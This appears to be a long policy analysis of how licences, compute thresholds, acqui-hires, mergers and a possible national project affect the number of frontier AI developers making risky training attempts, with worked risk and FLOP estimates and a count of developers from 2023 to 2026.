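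A training licence would have a direct effect, but its value depends on whom the regulator refuses. Suppose five developers each want to make one critical attempt, and the attempts are independent. Three are careful, each with a 2% risk of catastrophe, and two are careless, each with a 10% risk. If all five go ahead, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 24%. Refusing the two careless developers cuts this to 6%, but mistakenly refusing two careful ones cuts it only to 21%. If the regulator licenses all five, but its conditions reduce the careless developers' risk to 2% each, the chance is 10%. Good conditions can therefore reduce risk more than badly chosen refusals, even though all five developers go ahead.

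### The charge that licences protect incumbents

Critics of licensing have long argued that it protects established companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors and often help to write the rules. Secrecy added to this advantage in 2026, when the White House previewed its AI review framework to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers, as Stan (2026) describes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the administration to publish the framework. Anderljung and colleagues accepted in 2023 that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply.

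Supporters usually reply that the rules cover only very large developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers must publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits once they have spent $1 billion on AI over three years and have revenue above $50 million. Continuous checks by a licensed evaluator start at $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue, and a company of that size can pay for an evaluator. The White House also planned to exempt lower-cost open models from its reviews, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

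This is a good answer for small companies, which the current proposals would barely affect. It is less convincing for a well-funded newcomer about to reach the frontier, particularly if the law required a licence to train. The newcomer would have to apply without the record of earlier frontier models that its established rivals could cite.

Each newcomer that stays out means one fewer critical attempt. But high costs exclude the poorest applicants, who are not necessarily the most careless, and officials with wide discretion may exclude developers they dislike. The June letter raised this suspicion. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security reported speculation that the government was singling the company out. If officials refuse licences for such reasons, they will exclude some careful developers, which barely lowers the total risk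 in the five-developer example.

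## Compute thresholds and how long they keep the field small

A licence for frontier training, or a ban on it, needs a rule for which training runs it covers. The rule has to apply before anyone can test the model, so lawmakers have mostly settled for counting the operations used in training. Developers have to reserve chips months ahead, so they know roughly how much compute a run will take before it begins. An inspector can check the figure against the number of chips and how long they ran. Models trained with more compute have also generally been more capable.

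Training compute is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, so *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using a compute threshold only as a first filter. Developers whose models exceed it would notify the regulator and test those models, and the results would determine which precautions they had to take.

### Counting the operations

For most language models, a simple estimate comes close to the true figure:

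training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words that it processes. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

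6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is almost four times the threshold in European law and a little over a third of the one in California's.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters on each token, and the estimate should count only those. The estimate leaves out most of the compute used in reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model writes many trial answers and learns from those that score well. Writing an answer takes compute even if the developer discards it.

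According to the California Department of Technology, the state's legal definition of training compute covers the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition doesn't mention the compute used to generate training data for a smaller model with a larger one, although this data can make the smaller model much better than its own training compute would suggest.

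### What the thresholds require

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
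| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a report on each new model; larger companies also publish a safety framework | In force |

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", though the developer can contest this. The Commission can also apply the same duties to a model below that level if it is capable enough, and can change the threshold without a new law.

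In California, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training a model using more than 10^26 operations. It must then publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state periodic summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe, which is small for a company that spends billions on chips.

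None of these rules requires developers to get permission, so none directly reduces the number of attempts. Even a licence or a ban tied to a fixed threshold would weaken over time, because each year more developers can afford to exceed the threshold and a training run of any given size produces a more capable model.

### More developers can afford to cross

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed each compute threshold. It projects how much compute the world will use for training each year, divides that compute among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions seen in the past, and counts the models above each threshold.

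| | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Count in April 2025 | about 30 | about 2 |
| Median forecast for the end of 2026 | 77 | 24 |
| Forecast for the end of 2028 (90% interval) | 103–306 | 45–148 |

Each year is forecast to add more models than the year before. The number of developers grows more slowly, because one company can release several models. But a licensing office that opened in April 2025 with two models above 10^26 FLOP to examine would, on the median forecast, have had two dozen by now. Epoch AI also concluded from its own projections that regulators who use a training compute threshold must either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. It warned that its counts become less complete as a threshold falls behind the frontier, because fewer people document the smaller models.

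There is plenty of compute for newcomers. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. It added that their share could grow much larger within a few years, in which case a chip shortage might limit the number of developers regardless of the law.

### Dangerous capability sinks below the number

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how quickly this happens. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

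C = k ln F + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained by the same recipe, which gave an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

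If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today, it will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year. A ban at 10^26 would then no longer stop anyone from developing it.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mostly because k comes from only three families of Meta's models, with four models in each. The table shows how much the choice of family matters for a capability that now takes 10^26 operations.

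| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until it needs less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (LLaMA 2) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 20 months |
| 6-fold (average) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 20-fold (LLaMA 3.1) | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |

Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result, though they found no strong reason to discard it. Their full range of estimates runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain per year.

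A single rate probably does not apply to runs of every size, either. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms help large runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a method makes a run of 10^20 operations only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A developer confined well below the frontier might therefore benefit less from new methods than the table implies. The shortfall would be smaller for a run just under 10^26, which is large enough to benefit from nearly all of them.

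The same estimates suggest that a worldwide cap on training compute would roughly halve the pace of capability growth. Frontier models have gained about 0.55 units of capability a year on the scale used by Ho and colleagues, which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held constant, better algorithms alone would still add about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Every developer able to train up to the cap would therefore keep approaching the critical level while complying with the law.

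In an older forecast, CNAS, an American think tank, projected that rising costs could leave only a few companies at the frontier, while the cost of matching any given level of capability would fall by a factor of about 1,000 in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. That decline includes both cheaper hardware and better algorithms. High costs can therefore limit who reaches a dangerous capability first, but they do much less to limit who reaches it eventually.

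### Anthropic's disclosure

Lawmakers have reason to think that a threshold of 10^26 operations is already out of date. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably less. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, which Kaplan thinks has made training compute an insufficient guide to what a model can do. The compute figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from the company relayed on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

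"Most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to that post, guesses that the Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8 were below 10^26 but that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, were above it, with perhaps 3 × 10^26 for the first version of Fable. Nesov had earlier guessed about 3 × 10^26 for Opus, which fits Kaplan's remark that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associates leading models with about 10^27.

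These errors make it hard to check the forecast of 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so any current count relies largely on outsiders' estimates. If other companies are as efficient as Anthropic, the true number is probably below 24. That would be poor evidence that the field had stayed small, because developers would be reaching the frontier without crossing the threshold.

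In California, Anthropic would still be a frontier developer, and would have to keep its safety framework, if it had started training even one model above 10^26 operations. But it would have to publish transparency reports only for frontier models. It could choose not to publish one for a Claude model below the threshold, even if that model was the most capable in the world at some dangerous task. A rival that built an equally capable model without ever starting to train one above the threshold would have no duties under the law, whatever its revenue.

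A ban would have a larger loophole. If the world had forbidden training above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2026, Anthropic could lawfully have trained most of the models it released that year, though it might have found this harder without larger models to learn from. The European threshold has less of this problem because it is set at 10^25, so it still covers models somewhat below 10^26.

backslashN called the news bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, since hidden projects would need less of it. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. If the latest methods make training about three times as efficient, matching the first Fable would still take about 10^26 operations. On these guesses the number would still exclude Fable's successors, but with little to spare.

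### Lowering the number

A lower threshold is the easiest fix to write into law. Anthropic's draft bill treats models above 10^25 as frontier models, a tenth of California's threshold. Sacks objected in October that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), and argued again in November that the cost would fall on smaller developers and help their richer rivals. Kumar and Manning's forecasts partly support the objection, because they put about three times as many models above 10^25 as above 10^26 at the end of 2026.

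Cutting the threshold tenfold offsets about 15 months of efficiency gains at the central estimate. To keep up after that, the threshold would have to fall sixfold every year. Starting from 10^26, it would be below 3 × 10^24 within two years. At that level the rule would also cover companies that use older methods and whose models are far weaker. This would be tolerable if they only had to fill in a form, but a ban would stop a lot of harmless work.

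California's procedure for updating its definitions is slow. The Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature then decides whether to adopt them. The department must prefer definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify, which favors keeping some measure of compute.

### Following the leading model

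Lawmakers could instead define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute would apply to 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A licensing office could plan for that number, and small companies would probably never come near the threshold.

A threshold set as a fraction of the largest training run's compute suits a regulator that wants to watch the frontier. It is a poor way to limit critical attempts, because the threshold rises while the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls. Suppose the largest run is the first to reach the critical level and the threshold is a tenth of its compute. If the largest run grows fourfold a year and algorithms become six times as efficient each year, other developers could reach the critical level below the threshold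 after about nine months, compared with 15 months under a fixed threshold. The leading developer would also have to disclose its training compute truthfully, and the largest model might not be the most capable one.

### Testing what the model can do

Capability tests remain useful as training becomes more efficient, because they measure the finished model regardless of how much compute it took. They also detect gains that the size of the original training run doesn't reflect. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index and its reasoning model o3 scored 149, although GPT-4.5 had done better in pretraining. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training. Anthropic prefers to combine tests of final capabilities with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring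 and a measure of how much of the work of building new models is done by AI.

But a test can't be run until there is a model, so a compute threshold would still be needed to determine who must seek approval before training and submit to tests during it. That threshold could be quite low, since most applicants would pass quickly.

### Regulating the company

A rule can also apply to developers with large budgets, whatever the size of any one model. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and covers any organisation that has spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The FRONTIER Act's spending tests are similar. Either rule would probably cover Anthropic's efficient models, because a company spends heavily on researchers and experiments before it learns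 to train a model cheaply.

California may go further and apply baseline standards to all AI companies, whatever their size. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include such standards, along with independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. They would also let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Because the cap would apply directly to a dangerous activity, a company could not escape it by using less compute.

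Of these fixes, a spending test seems the best way to identify the companies now advancing the frontier, but it works less well on the companies that follow them. If the cost of a given capability falls fourfold a year, as CNAS estimated, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost less than Michigan's $5 million threshold in a little over two years. A small company that had learned the method could then train the same model without being covered by the law.

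## How mergers, acqui-hires and exits have changed the number of developers

Developers can also leave the frontier without a government order, because they run out of money, lose their staff or join a richer company. Since 2023, several start-ups that hoped to build leading models have given up, usually through a deal in which a larger company hired their staff without buying the business. Even so, roughly twice as many organisations train models near the frontier now as at the start of 2023.

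### How an acqui-hire works

In an acqui-hire, a larger company hires a start-up's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the start-up. *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026), a briefing from the American law firm Mintz, describes this as an increasingly common way for big technology companies to recruit scarce AI talent.

Microsoft's deal with Inflection, announced on 19 March 2024, is the best documented of these deals. Inflection was two years old and made a chatbot called Pi that ran on its own models. It had raised about $1.3 billion at a valuation of $4 billion, according to NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority later investigated, and its *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes the steps in the deal.

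Microsoft first paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up legal claims over the hiring. It then offered jobs to all of Inflection's employees, and almost all accepted. Co-founder Mustafa Suleyman became head of Microsoft AI, and co-founder Karén Simonyan became its chief scientist. A non-exclusive licence let the staff keep using what they had built at Inflection without risking a lawsuit. Microsoft also gained access to computing clusters, so nearly everything needed to train a model moved with the team.

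Microsoft paid Inflection $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the waiver of claims, according to American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors. The company survived, kept Pi and its models, appointed a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses. Five months later it limited how much free users could talk to Pi, to relieve the strain on its chips. By the end of 2024 its chief executive was saying that it no longer competed to build the next generation of models.

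American merger rules require companies to notify the government when they buy shares or assets above a certain value, which is $133.9 million in 2026. The Inflection deal was far larger, but hiring a start-up's employees is not a purchase of shares or assets, and a start-up that grants a non-exclusive licence still owns its technology. Companies therefore often treat these deals as outside the notification rules, and regulators may not hear of them until they are complete (MLex, 2026).

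### The deals that followed

In June 2024 Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, a start-up valued at over $1 billion that was building AI agents to operate office software. The founders and about 66% of the employees moved to Amazon, which reportedly paid around $330 million for a licence. Adept kept its existing models and continued to sell agents. It said its original plan, which included building general intelligence, would have meant focusing too much on fundraising.

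Two months later Google rehired Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left the company to found the chatbot maker Character.AI. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that again included a non-exclusive licence. Shazeer became a technical leader of Gemini, Google's main family of models. Character.AI kept its chatbots but stopped trying to build leading models. Its interim chief executive said training them had become too expensive even for a very large start-up.

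The best-known deals of 2025 involved companies that were not frontier developers. Scale AI, for example, supplied training data to other companies. In June Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and put its founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of Meta's AI work. Within weeks Scale AI cut 200 employees and ended work with 500 contractors, and one investor compared the company to a "gutted fish", according to the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

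In July Google hired the two founders and the research team of Windsurf, which made a coding assistant, and licensed its technology for a reported $2.4 billion. Cognition, another coding company, bought the rest of Windsurf and continued its line of coding models. Neither deal reduced the number of frontier developers, and both added staff to an existing developer.

### How xAI grew

Elon Musk's xAI has been through two mergers without any frontier developer disappearing. In March 2025 it bought Musk's social network, X. It raised $20 billion in January 2026, and on 2 February Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, agreed to buy it in an all-share deal that valued it at $250 billion, according to Asplund's *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026) put the value of the combined company at $1.25 trillion.

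xAI's mergers with X and SpaceX did not change the number of frontier developers, because neither X nor SpaceX trained frontier models. The SpaceX deal gave xAI, which was behind the leading developers, a richer owner, and Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) presents it as a way to catch up. The deal therefore probably made xAI more likely to make a critical attempt.

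SpaceX then bought the coding company Cursor for $60 billion, Moon (2026) reported in August in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. Cursor had trained its own coding models, and since April it had worked with SpaceX's AI division on training. Their first joint model was meant to compete with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Constantin (2026) in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*. When the sale closed, Cursor (2026) told customers it would have access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world". The sale combined two training efforts into one, with much more computing power than Cursor had alone.

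### What the competition authorities decided

Microsoft told the CMA that it had not acquired a business from Inflection, because employees had resigned one by one, Microsoft had set no minimum number who had to accept its job offers, and Inflection still owned its products. The CMA looked beyond the contracts and found that a team with shared projects, know-how and ways of working was worth more to Microsoft than the same engineers hired separately, and that the team continued at least Inflection's consumer work at Microsoft. It concluded that hiring such a team can count as a merger even if the buyer acquires nothing else.

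The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) cleared Microsoft's deal with Inflection in September 2024 because it found that losing Inflection would hardly weaken competition. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was about as capable as many of its rivals, but it had few users and had not attracted many more. Counting OpenAI's products as Microsoft's, the CMA found that Microsoft and Inflection together had 60–70% of UK visits to the chatbot sites it measured. Inflection contributed at most five percentage points of that.

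A safety regulator might read the same evidence differently, because a company with a capable model and few customers is a weak competitor but could still make a critical attempt if its investors kept funding it. Inflection's trouble keeping up makes such an attempt less likely, though the CMA had no reason to estimate by how much.

The CMA also examined partnerships in which a large company funds a developer. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation, according to its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* explains that Microsoft had held "material influence" over OpenAI, the lowest level of control in UK merger law, since 2019, so the CMA had to decide whether Microsoft had gained more control since then. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA accepted that Microsoft did not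 have even material influence over the French developer Mistral.

A staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025) examined the largest cloud companies' investments in AI developers. One concern was that such partnerships could affect other companies' access to chips and engineers. In January 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said the agency could examine a talent deal even if nobody had notified the agency of it, according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). The next day, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency was starting to check whether acqui-hires were "an attempt to get around" merger review, according to Reuters' *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). By June, the FTC was studying whether existing law was strong enough.

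Nvidia agreed in December 2025 to license technology from the chip designer Groq for $20 billion and hired its founder. The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid review (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*).

Competition law generally discourages consolidation. If regulators began blocking acqui-hires, some start-ups would stay independent and keep training models, though others would run out of money.

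### New developers

People who leave frontier developers often found new ones. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion in its first funding round at a valuation of $12 billion. In July 2026 it released Inkling, its first model trained from scratch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives the model 41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion training tokens, so by the usual formula the main training run took about

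6 × (4.1 × 10^10) × (4.5 × 10^13) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

This is just above the European threshold and about a ninth of California's.

Thinking Machines admits that its model Inkling is not the best available (Constantin, 2026, *Thinking Machines Inkling*). *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型* (董) reports that Inkling trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI and some Chinese ones. It also explains that Inkling's design draws on DeepSeek-V3 and that its later training used data generated by Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. A newcomer can save a lot of work by borrowing from developers who publish their designs and models.

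Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that SSI had raised $7 billion but had no product, and that a first model might be close. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia took a stake in July and that SSI expects the money to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months.

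Most of the other newcomers are Chinese. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both started in 2023, and large companies such as ByteDance and Tencent built up their own training programmes around the same time.

### The count from 2023 to 2026

The table counts an organisation if it had trained, from scratch and under its own control, a general-purpose language model no more than about a year behind the best model of the time. A subsidiary counts as part of its parent, but an investor and the developer it funds count separately. Outsiders have to judge whether a weaker company's model was within about a year of the best, so each total could be wrong by several.

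| | Organisations | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Character.AI, Cohere, AI21 Labs, Baidu, Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 10 |
| Entered by the end of 2025 | Inflection, xAI, Amazon, Nvidia, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent, Huawei, Meituan | +13 |
| Left by the end of 2025 | Inflection, Character.AI, Cohere, AI21 Labs | −4 |
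| End of 2025 | | 19 |
| Entered in 2026 | Thinking Machines Lab | +1 |
| December 2026 | | 20 |

Canada's Cohere and Israel's AI21 Labs kept training models but fell too far behind to count as frontier developers. Adept is not counted because the models it released were small.

Most of the growth happened in China, where the number of developers rose from two to ten. Elsewhere it rose from eight to ten, as newcomers slightly outnumbered the companies that left. American deals and competition law have little effect on the ten Chinese developers.

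The number of developers would be almost unchanged under a stricter rule that counted only the leaders. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic probably had the strongest language models at the start of 2023, and they lead now.

The rule also misses Safe Superintelligence, because nobody outside the company knows how good its unreleased models are. This is a serious gap when trying to limit critical attempts, because a company that sells nothing doesn't need to release a model before building a much more dangerous one. It might therefore join the list only after its first critical attempt.

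### Whether any attempts disappeared

Of the five acqui-hires of AI software and data companies described here, only those of Inflection and Character.AI removed a developer from the list. In both cases, the key people went to a company with far more money and chips. Microsoft had already trained large models when it hired Suleyman from Inflection, and in November 2025 it formed a team under him with the stated aim of building superintelligence. It now has its own frontier effort as well as a stake in OpenAI.

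As an invented example, suppose Inflection had a 10% chance of making a critical attempt without the deal. The deal then reduced the expected number of attempts by 0.1. If each attempt carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, that lowers the overall risk by about half a percentage point. But if the staff who moved to Microsoft raised its chance of making an attempt from 50% to 60%, they cancelled that benefit. The increase at Microsoft could easily be larger than the reduction at Inflection, because Microsoft had the resources that Inflection lacked.

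Acqui-hires can also waste talent. *Startup Acquisitions* (2023) models companies that hire a start-up's team partly to keep it away from a competitor, a practice the paper calls talent hoarding. Hoarding is most likely when a company can spot an important team before its rivals do. If the new employer makes poor use of the team, the whole field may advance more slowly. But in the same model the hiring company becomes a stronger competitor, so hoarding is a weak reason to expect fewer attempts.

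A merger is more likely to remove an attempt if the companies combine their training programmes. Google did this in April 2023, when it merged its two laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, which had each trained their own large language models. Their joint work became Gemini. The table shows no change because both laboratories already belonged to the same parent, but one line of leading models replaced two. The merged laboratory has since trained several generations of Gemini, so Google may still make as many critical attempts as the two laboratories would have made separately.

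Any reduction in the number of developers may also be temporary, because people can leave again. Shazeer left Google, founded a competitor and returned within about three years. Californian law makes most non-compete clauses unenforceable, so an American company that hires a rival's whole team usually cannot stop them from starting another company later. Unlike an acqui-hire, a requirement to hold a licence to train models would also restrict that new company.

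### Whether cost limits the field more than rules do

Costs have so far removed more developers than licensing or compute thresholds, which have removed none that outsiders know of. Character.AI cited the expense of training, and Adept did not want to spend its time raising money. The CMA heard that Inflection struggled to keep Pi competitive with the leading models, and that Microsoft had the money Inflection's team needed. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the largest models had been growing about 2.4-fold a year.

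But following the leaders costs much less. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run the size of Inkling's would take about 7.6 million chip-hours and cost about $15 million, less than 1% of the $2 billion Thinking Machines Lab raised in its first round. Salaries, failed experiments and later training would add a great deal. Still, $2 billion was enough to train a model behind the leaders, and if the cost of a given capability falls fourfold a year, as CNAS estimated, later entrants will need less.

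This explains how only three companies can be at the very front while the number close behind them has doubled. It also explains why rising costs do little to prevent the later attempts that consolidation is mainly supposed to remove.

Like the cost of a licence, the cost of training excludes the poorest developers rather than the most careless, and a start-up close to running out of money may have more reason to skimp on safety. Costs also limit the number of developers only while investors are cautious. Safe Superintelligence raised billions without a product, and one of its investors, Nvidia, sells chips to many frontier developers and gains when there are more of them. If investors lost their enthusiasm, the number of developers could fall faster than under any current law, but Google and Meta could keep training frontier models out of their own profits.

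## A single national project

No merger has yet combined the leading American companies' training programmes, and probably only the government could combine them. Nine of the 20 developers in the December 2026 count are American, ten are Chinese and one, Mistral, is French. Merging the nine American developers into one project would reduce the world total from 20 to 12. If each developer made one independent attempt with a 5% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would fall from 64% to 46%. This assumes that the other 11 developers carry on as before and that the new project makes only one attempt.

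### Contracts, emergency powers and nationalisation

The mildest way for a government to start a national project is to offer AI companies large contracts to join a joint venture, much as it hires Boeing or Lockheed Martin to build aircraft. The companies' ownership does not change, and any company that declines can keep training its own models.

The US government could also use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two powers. One makes a company fill government orders before anyone else's. Agencies use it regularly, and a national project could use it to get chips before other buyers. The other lets the president decide who receives scarce goods and services, and force a company to accept a contract. The government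 rationed copper and aluminium this way during the Korean War, but has rarely done anything similar since.

Hastings-Woodhouse points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) that rationing chips could amount to a ban on private frontier training. If the project took all the chips that frontier training needs, other developers would have to stop training, even though the state had not seized them. She notes that people dispute whether the Act could work this way in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The rationing would also have to be severe, because the largest companies use far more chips to serve their customers than a frontier run needs. At the chip speed assumed earlier for Inkling, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 chips for three months. A new law against private frontier runs would do less damage to ordinary business.

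In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which was refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein argues that the government would have a stronger case for demanding an existing product on new terms than for demanding a new product, such as a retrained model. An order to hand over models and staff to a joint project would go further than either. But the threat alone might be enough, as it was with release approvals that summer. The power may also lapse. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported in September that the Act was due to expire in December.

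Under full nationalisation, the state would own the companies. According to *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and Congress currently oversees about $200 billion of research and development. Buying one company worth $1 trillion would cost five times that amount.

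Keeping researchers may be harder than funding the project. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard (2026), a former engineer at a frontier developer, assumes that a determined government can change any law in its way. The author worries more about what happens next, because the state can seize a laboratory's chips and models, but its researchers can resign. Microsoft's deal with Inflection showed how much a developer can lose when its staff leave.

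### Winning a race or making fewer attempts

The best-known early case for a national project came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He presented this mainly as a forecast, but he also thought it was the only sane option.

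Aschenbrenner wanted the project to beat China, keep spies out and put superintelligence under an elected government instead of a chief executive. He also argued that competing companies might hurry through the most dangerous period, whereas a merged project could "spend some of our lead" on safety, for example by delaying a training run for three months. This would make each attempt safer and might reduce the number of attempts. But he also wanted the project to build AGI fast, so safety would have to compete with the government's reason for creating the project.

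The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was much more plainly about a race. The commission advises Congress on relations with China, and its 12 members approved the report unanimously. Their first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and would give their supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence orders. The plan doesn't require the companies to merge or stop competing, and the money could even add an attempt by keeping a struggling developer at the frontier.

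A third proposal, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), rests largely on the danger of espionage and warns that a secure project would be hard to set up. According to Fortune (2026), by June 2026 Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, was saying that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the companies. Karp meant this as a warning to other executives. That month Adam Thierer objected, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control on much the same grounds. That history is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it can't show whether AI is an exception.

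The later calls to nationalise came mostly from people worried about corporate power. In August, Schneier and Sanders proposed turning OpenAI and Anthropic into public laboratories if investors abandoned them, which has not happened. Local or regional bodies would run their data centres like water or power utilities. The public could then limit training according to its costs and benefits, instead of paying for "dueling training runs", and the laboratories would give up the goal of replacing people with AGI. Of these proposals, theirs comes closest to aiming for fewer attempts, though mainly to save money and protect the environment. But it covers only two companies, so the other seven American developers could continue and hire staff who left the public laboratories for higher pay.

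The journalist Spencer Ackerman went further on 30 October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), where he cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), he says the owners should receive nothing and names the Defense Production Act as the means. Ackerman treats nationalization as a question of whether the public or a few very rich men should be sovereign. Public ownership would settle that question, but it would not necessarily reduce the number of critical attempts.

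As of December 2026, the United States has no project of the kind Aschenbrenner predicted. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the country as already on a "soft-nationalization path", in which the government gains control of private developers step by step. The informal release approvals that began in the summer are closer to that path than to a merger.

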